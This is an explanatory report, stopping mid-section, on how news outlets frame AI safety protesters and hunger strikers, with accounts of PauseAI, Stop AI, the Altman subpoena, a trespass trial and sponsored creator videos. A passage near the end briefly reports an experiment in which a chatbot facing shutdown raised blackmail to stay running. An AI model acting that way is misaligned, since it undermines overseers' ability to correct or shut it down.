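# How the media portray AI safety protesters and hunger strikers

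## Who are the protesters, and what does it mean to say that the news frames them?

AI safety protesters demonstrate against the building of increasingly capable artificial intelligence because they expect it to end badly, and in the worst case to kill everyone. Their central worry is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The protests began in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most have consisted of a handful of volunteers with placards outside an office. The largest have drawn hundreds of marchers, and since September 2025 a few people have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies. Very few members of the public have seen a protest in person, so what they know of the protesters comes from news reports, photographs and clips, and depends on what reporters and editors chose to show.

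### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is the oldest of the groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traced its name to an open letter of that March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general models, until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In an earlier, more exact proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty and an international agency like the one for atomic energy. It would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if someone can guarantee their safety. The group set the threshold at a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a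 model), 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. It exempted narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images. Every leading model of 2026 is far beyond GPT-4, so a pause on these terms would now stop work at all the big companies.

PauseAI holds only legal protests. Its best-known branches are the American one, led by former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, and the British one, led by AI safety researcher Joseph Miller, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025).

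Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over civil disobedience, the open breaking of a law as a form of protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, wanted to use it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, and in 2024 the two men started their own group, which protests mainly at AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI, which it calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others use AGI for weaker AI that equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks, and keep "superintelligence" for AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every respect. Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, quoted Kirchner asking for a permanent ban on both. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders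 are committed to nonviolence.

The campaign Stop the AI Race has organised marches on AI companies in San Francisco since March 2026. One of its organisers is Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher. Its notice for the March event asked every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. A company that made this promise would give up nothing until its rivals stopped too. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march because its objective was one that companies could conceivably meet. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired this and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. In September the campaign made a different demand, calling on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency, as Trazzi (2026) announced in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*.

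The hunger strikers have made their demands as individuals, whatever group they came from. In September 2025, Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Trazzi followed him with a fast outside Google DeepMind in London, seeking much the same conditional promise that the marches later demanded. Elliot Callender, who is 22, has been on hunger strike at Anthropic since 23 November 2026, according to the day count in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He opposes recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own more capable successors, and has set eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast. Anthropic could meet one of them on its own by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside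 Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

These people protest alongside others who have different grievances. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August 2026, held rallies that October for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that an organiser from Stop the AI Race addressed the San Francisco rally, where people carried signs about data centres and water. Before one of the San Francisco marches, Trazzi relayed the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from the AI safety crowd and half from anti-data-centre and similar groups. A reporter who describes such a crowd as afraid of extinction, or as angry about water, is right about only some of the people in it.

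The main events between 2023 and December 2026 are these:

- May 2023: PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- 21 October 2023: a PauseAI day of protest, with seven places in six countries on the programme in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*.
- 13 May 2024: PauseAI protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: a Stop AI blockade at OpenAI's offices, and three arrests.
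- September 2025: the hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- November 2025: a subpoena for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a San Francisco stage, and later that month a lockdown of OpenAI's offices there over an alleged threat.
- 28 February 2026: a march through King's Cross in London, a date that rests on Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026).
- 21 March 2026: the Stop the AI Race march to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which Futurism covered.
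- 10 April 2026: the attempted firebombing of Altman's home.
- 11 July 2026: a second San Francisco march, which Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, followed for the local site Mission Local.
- 10 August 2026: a student occupation of OpenAI's office in Washington, the subject of Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.
- 17 September 2026: a rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference, which Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported for local television.
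- 20 October 2026: the Irreplaceable walkout in about 50 US cities and campuses.
- 23 November 2026: the start of Callender's hunger strike, then in its tenth day on 2 December.

### One protest, four stories

A frame is the choice of what to put first in a report and what to leave out. Readers infer from this choice what the story is about. The sociologist Erving Goffman set out the standard version of the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974). Every report has a frame, because no reporter can put everything first, and a framed report can still be entirely true.

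A label alone can frame a group. PauseAI members objected to the term "anti-AI" in Transformer's guide to the protest groups, saying that many of them are gadget lovers and techno-optimists who want to stop only AGI. Transformer amended the guide on 28 November 2025. In April 2026, the headline of Goldman's article in Fortune still used the phrase "the anti-AI groups".

An invented case makes the larger choices easier to see. Twenty people stand for two hours outside the office of a company called Larkfield AI. One wears a cardboard robot suit with a sign reading "Switch me off". Another, Ruth, is a nurse with a small daughter, and has given up a hospital job to campaign. The company locks its side entrance, and two police officers watch from across the road. The group hands in a letter asking Larkfield to support a bill, now before the state legislature, that would make companies publish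 their safety tests before they release a model. Then everyone goes home. Four reporters might open like this:

- As an oddity: "Office workers met an unusual sight on Tuesday: a cardboard robot pleading with passers-by to switch it off."
- As a personal story: "Ruth used to spend her Tuesdays on a hospital ward. Now she spends them on a pavement, because she is afraid her daughter will not grow up."
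- As a security matter: "Larkfield AI locked an entrance and police kept watch on Tuesday as activists who fear that AI will wipe out humanity gathered outside its offices."
- As a policy dispute: "Larkfield AI has yet to take a position on a bill that would force companies to publish their safety tests. On Tuesday twenty people came to ask for one."

All four versions are accurate. The oddity version is novelty framing, which presents a protest as news because it is strange or the first of its kind, and its writer may never mention the bill. The piece about Ruth is human-interest framing, which tells an issue through one person's life, body and feelings. Readers will learn her reasons, but only as facts about her. The security version presents a locked side door, an ordinary precaution, as evidence that somebody was dangerous, and its writer is likely to quote the police and the company.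 Only the policy version gives readers what they need to decide whether the protesters have a point. But it leaves out how small the protest was, and a story about a bill can make twenty people seem to represent many more.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar similarly distinguished between episodic news, which reports an issue through a particular case or event, and thematic news, which covers general conditions and outcomes. Protest coverage tends to be episodic because a protest is an event. Whether such choices change what audiences think is a separate question that experiments can test.

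### The protest paradigm

Coverage that leans towards the oddity and security versions follows what media researchers call the protest paradigm, a pattern of dwelling on protesters' looks, conduct and disorder more than on their arguments. The idea goes back to Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee's 1984 study of how the press reported Hong Kong protests in the 1970s. They argued that journalists see protests through a coherent ideological worldview, and that this determines what they focus on and what they leave out.

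Todd Gitlin had reached a similar conclusion in *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980), which examines how CBS News and The New York Times covered Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group in the American student movement of the 1960s. Gitlin found that reporters made light of the students' dress, age and language, played down the size of marches, gave small counter-demonstrations undue weight, and dwelt on quarrels inside the movement. He had once been president of the group, so he was not a neutral observer, but later researchers found similar habits in coverage of movements they did not belong to.

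Douglas McLeod and James Hertog gave those researchers something to count. Their early work dealt with anarchist protests in Minneapolis, where in 1992 they showed how reporters used the reactions of bystanders to set the protesters apart from a supposed general public. Their later list of devices, in the form that most studies use, runs roughly as follows:

- The reporter fits the event to a ready-made plot, such as a crime, a riot or a carnival.
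- Police and other officials supply the definition of what happened.
- Polls, bystanders or a low turnout serve as proof that the protesters stand alone.
- The report leaves out the protesters' goals and reasons, or treats the effort as pointless.
- The report exaggerates the threat, or dwells on harms such as blocked traffic.

Some accounts add a sixth device, ignoring peaceful protests altogether. This is more a form of selection bias (which protests get reported) than of description bias (how accurately reporters describe the protests they cover).

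To test for the paradigm, researchers draw a sample of articles, usually by a keyword search between fixed dates, and write a codebook of questions to ask of each one. Does clothing come up in the first three paragraphs? Does an official speak before any protester does? Does the article state the demand? Two or more coders then read some of the same articles separately and compare their answers. Simple agreement flatters them when a device is rare, so researchers correct for luck. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

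κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of articles on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder finds ridicule in 10 of 100 articles, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Then p_o is 0.9 and p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is low enough that many researchers would revise the codebook. Tone is especially hard to code because what one reader takes for gentle humour, another takes for mockery.

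Studies of this kind have often found these devices, but unevenly. Kaibin Xu coded articles in The New York Times and USA Today on Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality. Five devices together accounted for 66% of the variation in the articles' tone. Public disapproval accounted for the most and lawlessness for the least, with negative impact, spectacle and ineffective goals in between.

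Coverage varies with the protesters' tactics, their cause and the news outlet. Michael Boyle, McLeod and Cory Armstrong (2012) compared American and foreign newspapers and found harsher coverage where protesters used more extreme methods. In a study of sixteen Texas newspapers, Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow (2019) found that coverage was more dismissive of protests over racism against Black people and over Indigenous rights than of protests over health, immigration or the environment. In the Hong Kong press, Francis Lee found the pattern more often in conservative papers, and more often when protesters were radical or targeted the media themselves.

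These findings suggest comparing coverage of PauseAI and Stop AI. The two groups have similar fears, and their demands differ mainly in whether the halt would be permanent, but Stop AI has blocked doors while PauseAI stays within the law. If tactics drive the pattern, coverage of Stop AI should contain more of the devices than coverage of PauseAI, even in the same newspaper and month.

The main objection to the paradigm is that it fits the coverage of some protests poorly. The Los Angeles Times gave favourable coverage to the Great American Boycott, a mass protest for immigrants' rights in 2006. Eric Alterman argued in 2011 that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, had received kinder coverage than Occupy Wall Street despite drawing smaller crowds and having less public support. Al Jazeera English has presented protests as just and peaceful, nearly the opposite of what the paradigm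 predicts. Coverage also has to be compared with what happened at the protest. When people chain a door shut expecting to be arrested, a story that opens with the arrest hardly distorts the event, and a researcher who codes the story as "disorder" is recording something the protesters arranged.

Edwin Amenta, Neal Caren and Weijun Yuan partly address this by separating two questions that the paradigm treats as one, namely how much of a protest's action and demands a report conveys and whether the report is favourable. They call a favourable report that leaves out the demands "soft news", and one that explains the demands but is unfavourable to the protesters "hard news". The distinction looks especially useful for hunger strikes. A sympathetic profile of a hunger striker may avoid McLeod and Hertog's plots about crime or carnival without explaining why he thinks AI is dangerous.

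### Hallin's three spheres

In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of how American media covered Vietnam, Daniel Hallin describes three concentric spheres into which journalists sort views. The innermost is consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and don't look for opposing opinions. The next is legitimate controversy, which covers ordinary political argument, and here they feel bound to be balanced. The outermost is deviance, which contains views that journalists consider unworthy of a hearing and feel free to ignore, laugh at or treat as dangerous.

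A protest group would have moved from deviance into legitimate controversy when reporters began to treat it like a trade association, quoting its demand in its own words, asking the company to respond, and calling the group for comment on a bill even in a week with no protest. It would be moving toward deviance if reporters asked mainly about members' conduct or state of mind, or if they had specialists in extremism, rather than members, explain the group's beliefs. For a claim to reach consensus, reporters would have to state it as fact, without adding "activists say".

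The news can place a claim in one sphere and the people who make it in another. TechSpot's report on Callender pointed out that Anthropic itself warned in its share prospectus that AI might kill everyone. That warning is business news in a prospectus, but it can still come across as eccentric when it comes from a man on hunger strike outside the company's door.

Hallin also had in mind a few large outlets that most people followed. Audiences are now split among many outlets, and one newsletter may treat a group as a normal participant in debate while another site treats it as a joke. To show that PauseAI had moved from one sphere to another, a researcher would need to specify which outlets changed their coverage and when.

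### What studies of AI news have measured

Several studies have measured how the press covers AI itself. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage by roughly two or three to one, although worries about losing control of AI grew towards the end of the period. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles published by six British outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were prompted by a company's product, announcement or initiative. About a third of the people cited came from industry, roughly six times as many as from government. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that five newspapers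 mentioned benefits more often than risks between 2009 and 2018, but discussed the risks more specifically.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the balance of AI coverage. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) took 5,846 articles from the twelve months around the launch and used partly automated methods to sort more than 49,000 sentences by the kind of situation each described. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. Reporters linked AI more closely with danger and risk, and built more of their stories around experts and political leaders. Protesters can have had little to do with the change, because the twelve months end at about the time of PauseAI's first protest. By the time they gathered outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, warnings about AI were already news, and reporters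 could quote professors and ministers giving them.

All four studies measured coverage of AI, but none coded how reporters portrayed the people who protest against it. Nobody appears to have published such a study by early December 2026. Anyone who attempts one will have to decide which protests to include, because a search for "AI protest" in 2026 brings up campaigns against data centres as well as marches about extinction. For now, the evidence consists of individual articles, which can show that a reporter used a certain frame but can't reliably show how common it is.

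## How do activists try to get reporters and online audiences to notice them?

Most of these groups are too small to make news through turnout alone, so they try to be easy to report on. A local reporter needs something to photograph, someone to quote and a reason to run the story that day. PauseAI's guide for protest organisers covers all three. It advises them to pick a place that matches the message, such as a company's headquarters or a ministry, and if possible a date when something relevant is happening there. The guide then recommends settling on a clear request, more specific than a pause if possible, and writing a press release that explains why they are protesting at that place on that day.

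### What makes a protest cheap to report

Stop AI gave reporters an event to attend and photograph on 22 February 2025, when its members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Sam Kirchner announced the plan through a bullhorn. Guido Reichstadter then gave a short speech about the right to stop an imminent threat, put a steel chain through the door handles and locked it. He and others sat down in front. The offices were closed because it was a Saturday, so the chain could have kept few people from working, but a photograph of it needed almost no explanation. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police officers told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few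 feet to the public sidewalk. They refused. If they had moved, they would not have been arrested, and the protest would probably have received much less news coverage.

Reichstadter has often supplied the named person and the running count as well, and did so before he campaigned on AI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County in April 2022, and the 28 hours he spent on top of a bridge in Washington that June to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade. His fast outside Anthropic in 2025 lasted 30 days. A count lets an editor return to a story in which nothing else has changed. For instance, TechSpot's headline on Elliot Callender's fast mentioned that it was on its third day.

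Timing a protest to a deadline also helps attract attention, particularly if somebody else set the deadline. PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries in May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul, when some reporters were going to write about AI policy anyway.

### The subpoena on stage

Activists can get coverage by confronting someone famous, even if they have little else to attract reporters. On 3 November 2025, Sam Altman appeared before a nearly full house at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco to talk with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors. Two journalists from the news site SFGATE were in the audience, one of them its sports editor. Simon and Council (2025), in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*, described a man who rushed onto the stage from the second row moments after the talk began, holding out a piece of paper.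 He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena (an order to appear in court) for Altman. The host, Manny Yekutiel, blocked his way, took the paper and passed it to a security official. The audience booed as officers led the man out.

He was an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which was working on the defence of Stop AI members charged over their blockades. The office told SFGATE that its investigators had tried several times to serve Altman, at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. California counts the papers as served even if the recipient refuses to touch them. By the office's account, serving him on stage was a last resort, and there is no evidence that the office wanted publicity. Stop AI did want publicity, and overnight it took credit on X, called OpenAI's work the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing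 on earth", and promised the first trial in history at which a jury of normal people would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

SFGATE published its first report at 9.30 that evening. It described a man with a piece of paper and did not mention Stop AI, because nobody had yet connected him with the group. Yekutiel said he suspected a stunt. The journalists added the group's statement eleven hours later, at 8.30 the next morning, and the Public Defender's confirmation at 5.30 that afternoon.

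Pictures from the audience spread the story further. The Daily Beast used a YouTube Shorts video and a photograph from X. Futurism took its image from an X account that appears to belong to Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, so a member of the more cautious group may have helped publicise Stop AI's best moment. On 7 November the X account unusual_whales, which mostly posts market news, shared the clip with the words "Sam Altman was subpoenaed on stage". *Sam Altman Served With a Subpoena During a Public Event* (2025), from the cryptocurrency site Coin Edition, embedded that post. The story also reached Pakistan, through The Express Tribune (2025), and India, but lost detail on the way. Kanchwala's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Gets Legal Notice While Onstage At SFGATE Event* (2025), in the Free Press Journal, credited Stop AI, but its headline mistook the name of a news site for the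 name of the event. Storyboard18's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman served legal notice during public event* (2025) described Stop AI as a vocal critic of the company's "AI policies and ethical practices", which could also describe a group worried about copyright.

Reporters covered the serving of a subpoena to Sam Altman onstage very differently. *Warriors coach Steve Kerr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss leadership, innovation*, from the local television station KTVU, gave the interruption two sentences in a warm account of the evening and did not mention Stop AI or a trial. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* began with the boos and the ambush. Unusually, its reporter also interviewed Kirchner, one of the defendants, who argued that people could not switch off a machine more intelligent than they were. Landymore's *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage*, in Futurism,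 opened with "Sam Altman just got served" and got the day wrong, but it also explained the blockades and the group's aim, and noted that Altman himself had warned of human extinction. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* mentioned the protesters' trial in its first sentence and said, prematurely, that Altman would need to appear as a witness.

Of the four reports by SFGATE, KTVU, The Daily Beast and Futurism, all but KTVU's mentioned both the trial and the fear of extinction, and only The Daily Beast's gave a reason for the fear. None explained why the defence wanted Altman to testify, and without that explanation the episode looks like harassment. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* explained much later that the defence planned to argue necessity, which excuses an illegal act if the defendant did it to prevent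 a more serious harm. Altman had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", so he would have been a useful witness to the harm. According to Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*, a commentary on the talk, he told the audience that night that AI "could go really wrong", and people laughed.

### What happened to the trial

The three defendants, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, readily admitted to KQED that they had blocked OpenAI's business. They said they were going to court to raise awareness. Altman's lawyers got the subpoena thrown out in December 2025, a month after the clip had spread worldwide.

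Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, was the first to stand trial, in 2026. An hour before she was due in court, she held a press conference on the steps of City Hall with about 20 Stop AI members, most dressed in red. She gave her reasons for the blockade, the group set out its demand, and the AI researcher David Krueger spoke in support, none of which was in the clip. The group had emailed a press release, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed short notice, because the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday.

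Defendants who use a trial to publicise their cause compete with prosecutors, who have their own press offices. The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, but still convicted the defendant on all four counts. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) opened with the chained entrance and the list of offences, citing prosecutors for both. In her press release, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins gave no reason for the protest and welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end".

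Reporters came back when the judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She expected to serve seven and was to report on 14 August, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Reporters now had a date to plan for and one person to write about. In *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, Shugerman (2026) watched her for the San Francisco Standard on her birthday, the eve of her surrender, as she altered an old pair of jeans, talked to reporters and got ready for dinner with friends. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) brought the story to the Middle East, with an agency photograph labelled as coming from the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In Israel, ynet (2026) began its headline with "First in the world" and also gave her age.

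Even the claim that Kaufmyn was first is doubtful. KQED reported in December 2025 that Reichstadter was in the county jail without bond, accused of protesting at OpenAI in defiance of a court order. Kaufmyn may still have been the first to serve a sentence. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reported only that she "is believed to be" the first person imprisoned.

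Her case shows how hard it is for these activists to attract coverage that also explains their argument. The City Hall press conference was nearly all argument and drew one reporter, while the leap onto the stage and the birthday before jail drew dozens of outlets, or at least outlets in several countries, but left much less room for the argument. The comparison is rough, since the press conference was also badly timed. But a short news item has space for one surprising thing, and if that is a man on a stage or a woman's age, the reason for the protest goes further down, where an editor can cut it. Reichstadter thinks the attention is worth it. He told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason for Altman's subpoena. Gazetteer SF's reporter was less impressed, and wrote after the sentencing that Stop AI had received scattered coverage of its members'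 higher-profile protests and was still struggling to gain traction in San Francisco.

### PauseAI puts Google on trial

One way to get noticed is to stage something odd that nobody can describe without giving the argument behind it. PauseAI tried this on Monday 30 June 2025 with a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. Over the preceding weekend, about 60 volunteers from around the world had trained as organisers and communicators at a conference called PauseCon, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. On its event page, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), PauseAI UK had promised them the group's biggest protest so far and a chance to attract "the public, the media and British politicians".

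PauseAI (2025) set out the charge in some detail. At the Seoul summit in 2024 Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which PauseAI read as a pledge to test its models rigorously, take account of outside evaluations where appropriate and be open about the process, including any part that governments played. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a testing report. A "model card" followed about a month later and covered some internal evaluations. Google afterwards added a vague reference to external testers, and when Fortune asked whether governments had been involved, it declined to answer. PauseAI demanded three things:

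- a definition of "deployment" that counts a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models;
- a clear statement, for each release, of which government agencies and outside bodies test the model and when.

Passers-by learn from a picket that some people object to a company. PauseAI staged its protest against Google as a trial, with a defendant, a charge and evidence, so that onlookers could reach their own verdict. To find against Google, they only had to compare what it had signed in Seoul with what it published the following spring, and they didn't need an opinion about superintelligence. PauseAI still wanted a moratorium on frontier AI, and said so on its page about the protest, but it asked for something smaller that day.

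The turnout is uncertain. In *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, a preview in the Islington Tribune, Foot reported that the group expected more than 100 people. PauseAI afterwards called it the "biggest protest yet", but neither its event page nor the Tribune's report gives a count.

The local paper also didn't take up the charge as PauseAI might have hoped. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* opened with the warning that everybody could be wiped out. The headline came from Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and said that AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids". Loubser first mentioned the broken promise in the fifth paragraph, and mentioned the mock trial without describing the proceedings or naming the Gemini model. The reporter's choice is understandable, because Bergman had offered a much stronger line than anything about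 model cards, and PauseAI's own communications man, Bibby, had added that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die".

The accusation got better coverage two months later, without a mock trial. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing the company of violating its safety commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time the accusation itself was the news, because politicians were making it. It is unclear whether the mock trial helped win any of their signatures, and PauseAI's volunteers also lobby politicians directly.

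### Rules for staying on message

PauseAI gives its members written guidance on how to talk about AI risk. *Core messaging and talking points*, a self-described "spokesperson's playbook", says every representative must at least be able to explain the problem and PauseAI's proposals in plain language, and in the recommended tone, to anyone "from a journalist to a neighbour". It covers only the positions that matter most in public. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells members to defer to experts, on the grounds that the scenario is so extreme that people's first reaction is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". It also tells them to avoid jargon, partly for the sake of non-native English speakers, and to show that they are worried and angry, since this gives others permission to feel the same.

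PauseAI's *Writing press releases* recommends one-sentence quotations from people who are available for interview. It advises writers to paste the text into the email instead of attaching it, adapt it for local papers and avoid sending too many releases, because "you do not have that much news". PauseAI also has an orange brand colour, and its press page names three approved typefaces. Its rule on nonviolence is partly about publicity too, since the code of conduct that protesters accept calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message".

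In its press release for the London march of 28 February 2026, for example, PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300, named the companies on the route and made one demand, that chief executives publicly support a pause. The release included a quotation from Joseph Miller, director of the British branch, and called the march the largest ever AI safety protest. PauseAI had used almost the same words for its day of protest in October 2023, and "biggest protest yet" for the mock trial. Each claim may well have been true when the group wrote it, since a growing movement can break its own record many times. Every record gives reporters something new to put in the headline.

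Stop AI uses blunter language. At the chained doors, Kirchner said of OpenAI's staff, "They're literally building Skynet in there," a reference to the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Reichstadter has called the competition between companies a "suicide race". Reporters often quote this kind of language. SFGATE, The Daily Beast and Futurism all quoted the "attempted murder" statement, and they probably would not have quoted a sentence about third-party evaluation. But readers who see an accusation of murder without a supporting argument can only believe it or not, and most will have the gut reaction that PauseAI's strategy warns about. Stop AI's members also appeal to authority at times, often citing Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%.

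The groups also differ in how easy they are to reach. PauseAI's rules require working contact details. Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI had a "meager online presence" and that its organisers could be hard to reach, which may hurt a group that relies on publicity more than any slogan would. A playbook covers what spokespeople should say, but reporters choose what to quote, and Bibby's remark at King's Cross shows that the groups differ less in tone than their documents suggest.

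### Making their own media

Activists can also make or pay for their own media when reporters don't cover their argument. In spring 2026 about a dozen online creators finished an eight-week programme called the Frame Fellowship with an event in Berkeley. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, the fellowship supports people who already make videos, including former climate activists and a recruit from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. During the programme, fellows must devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which can include automation at work as well as catastrophe. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder, told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that his parents could understand the danger if somebody explained it properly, and that too many people in the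 field treat explaining as a nuisance. Michaël Trazzi, who organises the Stop the AI Race marches, was also a fellow.

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, has paid for 30 projects since it opened a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The accelerator's application form mentions a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Paying established creators can draw far more views than activists get on their own channels. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the same risks, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the early months of 2026. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. View counts do not show how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

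The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an opponent of the movement, has dismissed such efforts as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". His own side is also well funded. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. But the complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on who makes it, because people follow a creator believing that the opinions are the creator's own. When ControlAI sponsors an episode, viewers who notice the label can take the sponsorship into account. This is harder with a fellowship, because its condition applies to a share of everything a person makes for eight weeks rather than to a particular video. Most of the Frame fellows were also new to the vocabulary of AI safety, so they were learning the subject from the movement that wanted them to cover it.

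Funders and creators respond mainly by defending the work. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that the public, like him, now gets much of its information from creators. Frame sets the topic but lets fellows pick milder worries. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI through work and jobs. Green addressed the question of independence most directly. He said he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He added that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. This is decent evidence that ControlAI's money did not buy his opinion, but it doesn't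 help a viewer who finds a fellow's video without knowing the fellowship exists. In the same report, the Washington Post disclosed its own content partnership with OpenAI in one sentence.

Creators who can reach an audience without reporters still have to get people to click. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown had raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. Hardly anyone watched it until he found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. He has since moved from industry news towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, which he said appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

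## How much coverage do AI protests get for the size of their crowds?

Stunts and paid videos bring attention to groups too small to draw large crowds. Sociologists have measured how much coverage other protests of a given size usually get, which provides a baseline for judging whether these groups get more than their numbers would normally earn. They look separately for selection bias, which arises when the protests that editors choose to cover differ systematically from the rest, and for description bias, such as a wrong number of marchers or a missing demand. Readers can find description bias by comparing accounts of the same protest, but finding selection bias requires information from outside the news about protests that went unreported.

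### What a crowd usually earns

McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of protest*, avoided this problem by using police records. They searched The New York Times, The Washington Post and the news programmes of three national television networks for each demonstration that police had on file for Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991. A German-language article on the same material, *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, gives totals of 1,209 demonstrations for 1982 and 1,856 for 1991.

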